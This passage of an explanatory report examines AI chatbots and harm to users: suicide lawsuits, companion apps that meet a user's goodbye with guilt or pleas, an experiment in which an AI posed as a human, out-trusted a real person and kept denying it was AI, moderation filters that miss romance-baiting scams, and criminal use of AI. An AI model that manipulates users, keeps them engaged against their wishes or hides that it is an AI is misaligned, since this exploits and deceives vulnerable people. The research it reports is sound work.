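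They cannot show what would have happened without ChatGPT. A civil court only has to decide what is more likely than not, and a product's maker can be liable even if the product was not the sole cause of a death. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's past counts strongly against the idea that ChatGPT first made him suicidal. OpenAI also says he obtained information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI product, which weakens the claim that he depended on ChatGPT for it. Neither point answers the allegation that ChatGPT isolated him. Isolation matters because someone who has been at risk for years can survive if a relative notices in time.

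The parents' evidence has weaknesses too. Their lawyers stress that Adam's use rose sharply after OpenAI changed its rules in February 2025. But by their own account, ChatGPT began giving him information about methods in January, so that change cannot explain how the harmful replies started, though the earlier change in May 2024 might. His growing use could also have been a symptom of his worsening condition.

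In the Habib case, the family's lawyers say that Mathias had no earlier mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If this is right, OpenAI can't point to the kind of history it describes in *Raine*. But teenagers often hide suicidal thoughts, so a lack of known problems is weaker evidence than a careful clinical assessment would be.

Counting deaths among users doesn't establish a cause either. Around 14,000 people die by suicide worldwide each week. In August 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, or roughly one person in twelve. If they were typical of the world's population, about 1,200 of them would die by suicide each week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Altman's estimate of 1,500 is not far from that. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 10 percent, the weekly total would rise or fall by about 120. In either case, more than a thousand users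 would die each week, and some of their transcripts would be disturbing.

Lawsuits are also a biased sample, since a person whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a hotline has no reason to sue. They can reveal a dangerous failure, but they cannot show whether the product prevents more deaths than it causes.

The outcome of a case may not show whether ChatGPT caused a death. A state could win by proving that OpenAI misled consumers about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. If a court decides that OpenAI had no legal duty, the company could win even if the chatbot contributed. A settlement would leave the question open. A verdict for the Raines would concern GPT-4o as it worked in early 2025, not the models that people use now.

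## Companion apps: comfort for lonely users and pressure to stay

The Raines accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to make users dependent. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are a better place to study that kind of accusation, because they sell companionship. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has led research on both their benefits and harms. In one set of experiments, talking to a companion chatbot made people less lonely. In another, popular companion apps often responded to a goodbye with guilt trips, needy messages or reasons to stay.

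### Fifteen minutes of feeling heard

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute activity. Loneliness fell by about 7 points among those who chatted with an AI companion, and by about as much among those who chatted with another person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a human. The researchers excluded half of their 601 recruits, mostly for failing a check question that seems to have confused them, but the results were similar with those people included.

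In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported each day how lonely they felt. Average loneliness was 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, a small effect (0.20). After their sessions, the chatbot users were less lonely than the other group, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days. But loneliness declined over the week in both groups, and at least as fast among people who never used the chatbot, so the experiment shows relief after each session but does not show that the chatbot reduced loneliness lastingly.

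To find out what causes the relief, the researchers gave the same language model three sets of instructions and tested the resulting chatbots on 1,381 people. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant. It did not change significantly with a chatbot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. When users rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, the companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's competence did.

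The companion in the last two experiments kept a summary of what each user had revealed, and if the user was silent for two minutes, it sent a message such as "Are you still there?" A considerate friend might do the same, but so might a company that wanted longer sessions. De Freitas and colleagues did not test the companion without these features, so it isn't clear whether the comfort depends on them.

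### How apps respond to a goodbye

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six popular apps. A language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers rated 59 percent of replies from PolyBuzz as emotionally manipulative, 57 percent from Talkie, 31 percent from Replika, 26.5 percent from Character.AI, 13.5 percent from Chai and none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The often-quoted average of 37 percent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31 percent.

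Many users close the app without saying goodbye, so the chatbot has no farewell to respond to. In three collections of real conversations, about 12 to 23 percent included a farewell. If chatbots responded to 37 percent of those farewells with manipulation, roughly 4 to 9 percent of conversations would be affected. However, farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users may encounter manipulation more often.

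The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
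|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The most effective reply kept people for about 82 seconds longer than a neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to messages, not time. The hint made people curious, and the other tactics often made them angry enough to reply. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were replying just to be polite.

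The last column suggests that competition won't remove these tactics. People said they would abandon an app that begs or grabs, but the hint put them off no more than a neutral farewell did. A company that tracked both usage and cancellations would therefore have good reason to keep the hint.

These experiments cannot show how people react after months of such messages, or whether any company intended the messages. A developer may have written instructions to discourage leaving, or training may have produced the behavior unintentionally. On apps with fictional characters, a character grabbing the user's arm may also be ordinary role-play. The effect on a user who wants to log off is much the same in each case, but only a deliberate tactic would show that the company set out to exploit its users.

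### Loneliness and reliance over several weeks

Longer randomised studies have mostly found no lasting benefit. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes an experiment at the university with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only texting another student reduced loneliness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika made no overall difference to their loneliness, social health or relationships.

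The Canadian result seems to contradict the finding that a chatbot relieves loneliness as well as a stranger does. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness right after each conversation, while the Canadian researchers looked for a change over two weeks. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), points out that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. Unlike a chatbot, a fellow student can also introduce you to other people.

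The best evidence on how a chatbot's manner affects attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal numbers to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version displayed emotion, talked about itself and showed a personal interest in the user.

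At first, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, and averaged 6 points higher with them than with the colder ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less. Overall, 23 percent of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one additional person would develop it.

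Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit also faded. After four weeks, these versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, while the most intense version put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less relationship-seeking than the moderate version, so making such a model a little warmer could increase attachment.

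*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how far to exceed the five minutes, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

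The two trials had different results on which conversations create reliance. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional subjects relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics. In the MIT trial, people assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics, although this difference disappeared with heavier use. The trials used different comparison groups and measures of reliance, so both results could be right.

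In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) studied 625 active ChatGPT users who stopped using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, and the difference was still present two weeks after people resumed. Most participants had mainly used AI for practical tasks. Without it, some asked other people for help, which suggests that even AI used for practical tasks can replace some human contact.

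*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed adult Character.AI users for about a year. People who kept up heavy or personal use had slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The study was not randomised, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers measured time with other people only in that survey, so the app may have displaced friends, but people who had lost friends may equally have turned to the app.

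Average results could hide a benefit for isolated people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a survey of older adults in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for company were less lonely, and the difference was larger among people with fewer human connections. But among people who used AI for company, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. The survey was done at one point in time, so it can't show that AI caused either difference.

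Overall, the evidence suggests that the comfort is real but usually brief. It is less informative about the people at greatest risk, because the trials assigned only 5 to 15 minutes of use a day. Adam Raine was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, according to his parents, and researchers could hardly assign anyone that much use.

### Why comfort and time spent rise together

Suppose a retired nurse who lives alone tells her companion app on Monday that she is dreading a hospital scan. On Thursday evening, it messages her to ask how the scan went. The app's memory makes the question possible, and its human-like persona makes the question feel like concern. She may be glad to be asked, but the unprompted message also brings her back to the app, which gives the company another session.

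Now suppose the message says the companion has been miserable without her. If she opens the app and stays for 20 minutes, the company's usage figures look the same. A company that optimises only for time spent can't tell support from pressure, and will tend to get more of whichever keeps users in the app longer. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which benefit from longer use.

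In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants said that their companions often expressed needs of their own, which made them feel responsible for the companion's well-being. One companion constantly asked a woman to reassure him of her love. Recognising a commercial motive doesn't necessarily break the attachment. Another participant suspected that unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but still thought that her companion might be afraid of being ignored.

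Memory may matter less than the persona. The Raines partly blame ChatGPT's memory for Adam's dependence, but when Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot with memory, the memory had little effect on attachment. Participants noticed it, but they also thought that relationship-seeking versions without memory knew them better than colder versions did. Memory could still matter more over a year, when there is much more to remember.

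Every reply requires computing power, so heavy use does not guarantee a profit. Fang and colleagues cite figures showing that Character.AI handled 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. Yet its bankruptcy papers show that it was losing money (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). A company in that position has a strong incentive to earn more from each user.

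### The Garcia case and Character.AI's bankruptcy

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker and Google in a Florida federal court over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had become deeply involved in a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the app's characters. Garcia alleged that the company had designed a dangerous product and marketed it to children, and that the character had presented itself as a real person, a therapist and a lover. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred her claims.

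In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Whether it is speech could be hard to decide when a chatbot manipulates a user who is saying goodbye. If a company trains its chatbot to detect farewells and delay them, the delay looks like a product feature, but the same words look more like expression when a fictional character begs a user to stay during a role-play.

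In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It limited teenagers to two hours a day until the ban took effect in November. The ban protected them from manipulative goodbyes but removed whatever comfort they found in the app. Zhang and colleagues surveyed only adults, so we can't tell from their results whether teenagers were better off.

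In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several similar suits, which were dismissed that October. No jury considered whether the app had contributed to Sewell's death, and no higher court reviewed Conway's ruling.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which allows a business to keep operating under court supervision. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that cites high costs and possible liability from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. The lawsuits therefore seem to have contributed, but the company's product was also expensive to provide.

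On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named the bidder that won the app with an offer of more than $32 million. 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) reported that the company had once been worth over $1 billion. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said that users' safety had "remained a priority" and that the new owner was committed to the same standards.

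The sale also shows what can happen to users' chat histories. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale over the privacy of children's data. They said the company held chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them minors'. The final deal excludes minors' accounts and data, but adults who confided in a character may have their conversations transferred to a company they never chose. States were still objecting ahead of a December court hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

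### Keeping the comfort without the pressure

The easiest change is to answer a goodbye with a goodbye. Flourish did so in all 200 tests, so a companion app can work this way. Users would probably lose very little. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1,160 adults, people's ratings of how much they expected to enjoy continuing the conversation were around 57 out of 100 after both a neutral farewell and a hint of something more to say. The company would lose more, because it would give up the extra minutes.

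Changing the persona is harder. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the colder versions just as helpful, became less attached to them and liked them more as the weeks passed. But a cold manner would remove much of the immediate comfort, since the formal assistant in the De Freitas experiment relieved loneliness far less than the caring companion. The coldest version in Kirk's trial also left 16 percent of those who said goodbye feeling worse, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions.

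A better compromise might be a chatbot that acknowledges the user's feelings without claiming to have needs of its own. It could tell the nurse that waiting for a result is frightening, but it would never say that it had missed her. This seems promising because much of the relief comes from feeling heard, which a plea for attention doesn't provide. None of these experiments tested that combination.

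Companion apps could message a user first only when the user has asked them to. The nurse could ask for a message after her scan and receive no others. This limit is also untested, and it might fail people who are too depressed to ask for anything.

Zhang and colleagues propose companions that bring people together, for example by joining a conversation between friends or suggesting an activity for a family. They did not test this either, but the Canadian experiment indirectly supports it, since pairing students with each other reduced loneliness and a chatbot did not. An app could offer to match two lonely users who live nearby, though it would have to protect them from people who join to exploit them. Kraut and Yang's results give some support for regular breaks, but their participants used general-purpose assistants. Someone with no friends to call might find two weeks without a companion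 much harder.

Each of these changes could reduce the time people spend on an app, so a company that depends on advertising or subscriptions may not make them voluntarily. Some states now regulate companion chatbots. Companies already compare versions of their apps to see which keeps people on longer. They could use the same method to find out whether a new feature leaves users less lonely and spending more time with other people after several months.

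## The romance scam experiment: an AI that wins trust in order to deceive

The victim of a romance scam is wrong about who is writing and why, whereas people who use a companion app usually know they are talking to software, even if the company exploits their attachment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested how well an AI could play the scammer's part. Over a week of texting, 22 volunteers trusted an AI they believed was human more than they trusted a real person, and they were more than twice as likely to do what the AI asked.

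### What insiders said about the work

The paper is about "romance baiting", in which criminals befriend or court someone online and then persuade them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in such scams, mainly in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these workers, 115 had held low-level jobs, and most of them were survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

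Low-level workers look for people who will reply to a stranger, then spend weeks or months winning their trust. Senior staff take over to get the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust, which consists almost entirely of text conversation. The paper's abstract applies this figure to scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this division alone.

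The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. They mostly used it to polish the tone of messages, translate them or draft replies. Someone nervous about writing to a new girlfriend in her own language might use it for the same things. A few gangs were experimenting with more automation, but nobody described an AI that built a victim's trust entirely on its own. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

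### A week of texting with two strangers

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, leaving 22. The volunteers believed the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would text two people for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' tactics. The other was an AI that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and partly on GPT-4o. Both had invented life stories and followed a similar plan for building trust, but the conversations stayed platonic.

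On standard questionnaires afterwards, participants reported trusting the AI more overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about seven of every 1,000 such experiments. The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). Participants also rated the AI as more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.076).

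On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent, about ten people, and the human partners persuaded 18 percent, about four. If three of those ten had declined, the gap would have halved.

One participant described the AI as "a very good listener" and said it made them feel "heard and understood". De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion chatbot relieved loneliness by making users feel heard, so the scam AI seems to have won trust through the same quality that comforts people.

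Some participants briefly suspected the truth but accepted an excuse. One asked the partner outright about using AI, believed the answer, and said after the experiment, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result might also mean that the signs were noticeable to anyone with a reason to look.

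### What the harmless request can stand for

The app stands for the fake investment platform that a scammer would recommend at this point. The request therefore tests whether trust leads to action, which a questionnaire can't show. But a person who installs a free app might still refuse to put £5,000 into it, and the researchers say that the 46 percent is not an estimate of how many people would lose money. In addition, the AI recommended a productivity tool and the human recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may simply have preferred the tool.

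It is also unclear whether the AI would beat a real scammer. The university employees had neither months of practice nor a gang threatening them, so an experienced scammer might have done better. But scammers often hold dozens of conversations at once, which must make it hard to listen well.

Gressel and colleagues think their participants were probably more familiar with technology than typical victims, so the real danger may be greater. This is plausible, but participants also had more reason to trust their partners. A university had introduced them and paid them to keep talking, whereas most people can ignore a message from an unknown number. The experiment does show that a commercial model from early 2025 could keep up a friendship for a week while posing as a human.

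An ethics board approved the deception because telling participants the truth beforehand would have spoiled the test. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress and banned links, pictures and calls. Software searched the messages for signs of distress, staff reviewed the chats twice a day, and the team had rules for stopping a conversation. At the end, the researchers told participants the truth and offered to delete their data. The team recorded no cases of distress, but the participant who lost a "new friend" shows why a longer or romantic version would be hard to justify. The researchers withheld the AI's code and full instructions.

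### Supportive chatbots and personal information

Trust can also make people reveal things about themselves. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different instructions. An ordinary chatbot had no instruction to collect information. A direct one openly asked for personal details. Another gave useful answers before asking, and a supportive one did the same but also showed empathy, validated people's feelings and promised confidentiality.

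The supportive chatbot obtained much more information than the ordinary one, but the two that asked without sympathy obtained the most. However, people expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot, one of those two, and in none with the supportive one. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the two unsympathetic chatbots, four to the supportive chatbot and three to the ordinary one.

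Emotional support therefore didn't make people reveal more than a direct request did, but it made them more comfortable and more truthful. They trusted the supportive chatbot as much as the ordinary one that wasn't trying to collect anything. A fraudster would find a few true facts about a widower's savings and late wife more useful than many invented ones.

The participants were paid volunteers in a short online study. They mostly disclosed details such as age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income. The experiment doesn't show how much someone would confide after a month.

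### Why filters miss a kind message

Gressel and colleagues also tested three tools that developers use to detect harmful content: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They could not ethically send victims' real conversations to these companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering a week. Specialists in such scams checked 40 percent of the dialogues. For comparison, the researchers created the same number of tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats. They counted a dialogue as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it.

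| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 (% flagged) | OpenAI (% flagged) | Perspective (% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Romance baiting | 2.0 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting dialogues and found that the tools had flagged them for the wrong reasons. One tool had labeled affectionate teasing as harassment. Each dialogue contained at least 210 messages, so even if such errors were very rare, many dialogues would contain one and be flagged. The researchers therefore put the true detection rate at zero.

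The OpenAI and Google tools look mainly for abusive language and missed every type of scam, so their results reveal little about romance baiting. Llama Guard's result is more informative because it caught most of the other scams. Those contain threats or suspicious demands for payment, whereas one real romance scammer reminded a victim, "Don't forget to have lunch on time!" A daughter or a chatbot that supports people with depression might write the same thing. The harm lies in the sender's purpose and the later demand for money, neither of which appears in the message. A filter strict enough to block it would also block many ordinary, kind messages.

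The test dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, and a filter might detect that request more easily than the conversation leading up to it. But in the scams that insiders described, a senior colleague asks for the money. If he writes that message himself, the AI provider never sees it.

The researchers suggest examining whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to investments. This makes sense, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose one in 1,000 affectionate conversations is a scam, and a detector catches 90 percent of scams but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest conversations. Among a million conversations, it would catch 900 scams and flag 9,990 honest ones. An alarm could justify a closer look, but closing accounts automatically would punish about 11 honest people for every scammer.

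### AI in real romance fraud

Journalists have found independent evidence that supports the interviews. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (ABC News, 2026), from an Associated Press investigation, tells the story of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a Singaporean woman, often chatted with more than 100 people at once, and had four days to make each of them fall in love. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. He used software built with American AI models. The investigation found that developers of such tools relied chiefly on ChatGPT and Gemini, but found no evidence that the AI companies had broken the law. The reporters used tens of thousands of leaked files and interviewed 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers (Kinetz, 2026, *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation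 into how US tech is abused*).

The AI company Anthropic (2025) also included a romance scam bot among its case studies of misuse. According to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users on the messaging service Telegram and advertised Claude as a "high EQ model", meaning an emotionally intelligent one.

A more recent case involved a network of fake dating apps, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that more than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people. El Khyat (2026), in *AI has officially entered the dating scam business*, describes what is probably the same network and says that users bought virtual coins to keep talking. iMagazine's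 *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026) reports that the AI conducted the conversations and a human stepped in briefly to make them seem authentic. The gang did not need a fake investment at the end, because it could charge for the conversation itself.

Three people admitted to a $9 million dating-app fraud with victims in 25 US states, Germany and Austria, according to Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (2026). The AI mentioned in that case was not a chatbot but a tool that produced video.

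Criminals clearly use chatbots in romance scams, but the total damage is unknown. KSL reports that losses to romance scams rose 38 percent in 2025. In Britain, reports of romance scams to Lloyds Banking Group rose 24 percent in the year to August 2026, and 59 percent among people aged 18 to 24, according to SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026). None of these figures separates scams that used AI from those that didn't, so they don't show how many victims would have been safe without AI.

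### Which countermeasures could work

An AI company can look for suspicious accounts as well as suspicious messages. An account that writes love letters under 40 names to hundreds of people stands out, even if each letter is harmless. This is probably the best method for finding something like the dating-app network. It would work less well against a worker who pastes one conversation at a time into ChatGPT, because he looks like someone who wants dating advice. The method also requires the company to examine the intimate conversations of honest users. If an AI contacts victims directly, investigators need to find out who runs it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) studies this problem and includes romance baiting among its test cases.

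Gressel and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, all instructed to pose as human, whether they were AI. Each model was asked in five different wordings, 20 times each, and the models kept up the pretence all 300 times. Companies could train their models to admit the truth whenever someone sincerely asks, whatever the operator wants. Honest users would lose very little, apart from some awkwardness in fiction and role-play, and the participants who became suspicious would have had a true answer. But the rule would not expose a human who sends messages drafted by ChatGPT, because he can truthfully say that he is human. He could also pass the tests that the researchers suggest, such as counting tasks that people do better than AI, and newer models may pass those as well.

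Another weakness of warnings is that the victim may already suspect the truth. *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) tells the story of Jean Booth, an American woman who waited for a boyfriend she had never met or spoken to on the phone. Part of her knew he would not come. He then wrote that he was stuck and in danger, and asked her for money again. Someone in her position would gain little from learning that online lovers can be fake. A warning might help more before the attachment forms, or if it were about the money rather than the person. "Never send money to someone you haven't met" is good advice even for someone who is sure the love is real.

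Payment checks come at the point when a scam begins to look different from a friendship. A bank can delay a large transfer to a new recipient, ask what it is for and explain how such scams work. Lloyds customers aged 75 to 84 lost an average of £9,051 each, an amount that a bank could reasonably question. SmarterArticles quotes a paper by the economists Xieyu Yin and Fenghua Wen: "Trust can attract fraud when it delays verification." Their model concerns sellers in a market rather than romantic relationships. A victim may still insist on paying, and a series of small purchases of virtual coins would look like spending on a game. None of these studies measured how much money payment checks save, so the case for them rests only on reasoning so far.

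### When anyone can download the model

Some companies publish their models' weights, the internal numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. The company doesn't see the conversations, can't close the user's account and can't recall the copies. Users can also fine-tune the model, which may weaken its safeguards.

Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, tested AI romance scams in a simulated online world. The safeguards of the most advanced commercial models held, and very small models weren't capable enough. Medium-sized downloadable models could carry out the scam and didn't refuse, and they cost over 90 percent less than human labour. If that is right, the cost advantage of forced labour, which insiders described in 2024 and 2025, has disappeared. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests*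 (2026) reports that the researchers tested 19 models in 190 runs. In 21 runs, all with downloadable models, the AI sent an email asking for a bank transfer. The victims were fictional, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would have paid.

The good result for commercial models seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which Claude and GPT-4o played their role without difficulty. Safeguards may have improved since then. The simulation also included the request for money, which reveals the purpose much more clearly than a week of friendly conversation. Safeguards that hold in a simulation still don't stop everyone, since criminals misused Claude in the cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026.

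Anthropic's report also shows that banning a user does little to stop a system that runs locally. The company closed the account of a consultant who had used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the platform ran on a local model, so the ban did not affect it.

Downloadable models have benefits for emotional support. Zhan and colleagues chose them for ethical reasons, to keep participants' conversations on the university's own computers, and a clinic could protect its patients in the same way. But this privacy also hides a fraudster's conversations from AI companies, and a new law could not remove the copies that people already have.

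Preventing scams that use these models therefore falls mostly to dating sites, messaging services and banks. A bank can question a £9,000 transfer without knowing which model wrote the love letters, or whether a person wrote them.

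## How ChatGPT answers a user in crisis: refuse, refer or keep talking

When someone talks to a chatbot about suicide, there is often no third party who can step in, as a bank can when the victim of a romance scam tries to pay. The chatbot's reply may be the only response the person gets that night, and the company behind it has to decide in advance what kind of reply it should be. Since October 2025, OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to keep supporting people in crisis while directing them to help. Newer models respond better than older ones to users who talk openly about suicide. But in independent tests published in October 2026, chatbots left out a referral in about a quarter to a third of the cases that seemed to need one.

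### Four possible replies

Suppose a man who has lost his job tells a chatbot at two in the morning that he can't see a reason to go on. The chatbot could respond in roughly four ways, illustrated here with invented replies.

- Refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't talk about this subject."
- Crisis referral: "If you are thinking about suicide, please call or text 988 now."
- Continued support with a referral: "Losing your job has clearly worn you down. Are you safe right now? You can call or text 988, and we can keep talking in the meantime."
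- Guided safety planning: "Who could be with you tonight, and what has helped you through nights like this before? Let's write that down, with the number to call if it gets worse."

The number for the US crisis line is 988. A safety plan is a short list that someone prepares for times when suicidal thoughts become strong. It usually includes warning signs, things that help and people to contact.

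A refusal can't give the man dangerous information, but it leaves him alone with the problem. A hotline number helps only if he uses it. A chatbot that keeps talking can find out how serious the danger is, but it has more chances to write something harmful. Safety planning is the closest of the four responses to clinical work, so a chatbot that does it badly could do more damage than one that only gives a number.

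### OpenAI's changes since October 2025

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained how this routing works in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced later that month, responding to what Turley called "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o. ChatGPT routes each message separately, so a different model may answer a distressing message, and ChatGPT says which model is active only if the user asks. Routing lets a more careful model answer when the risk is highest, but the user may notice that the replies suddenly sound different from the ones they are used to.

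OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a larger change, made with the help of more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. Clinicians reviewed the guides, wrote model answers and rated different models' replies. The company then trained ChatGPT to recognise indirect signs of suicidal thoughts, avoid confirming delusions and support users' relationships with other people. It also expanded access to hotlines and added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

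In the company's examples, the model refers the user to help and keeps talking. In one, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, says clearly that no aircraft can do this, suggests a breathing exercise, and recommends contacting a doctor, a friend or 988. It then offers to keep talking and asks which part feels most frightening.

Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 with "safe completion", which aims to balance helpfulness and safety. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which help ChatGPT detect a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over several messages or chats. For example, a question that seems ordinary on its own may suggest a risk when read with what the person wrote last week.

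### How OpenAI measured the improvement

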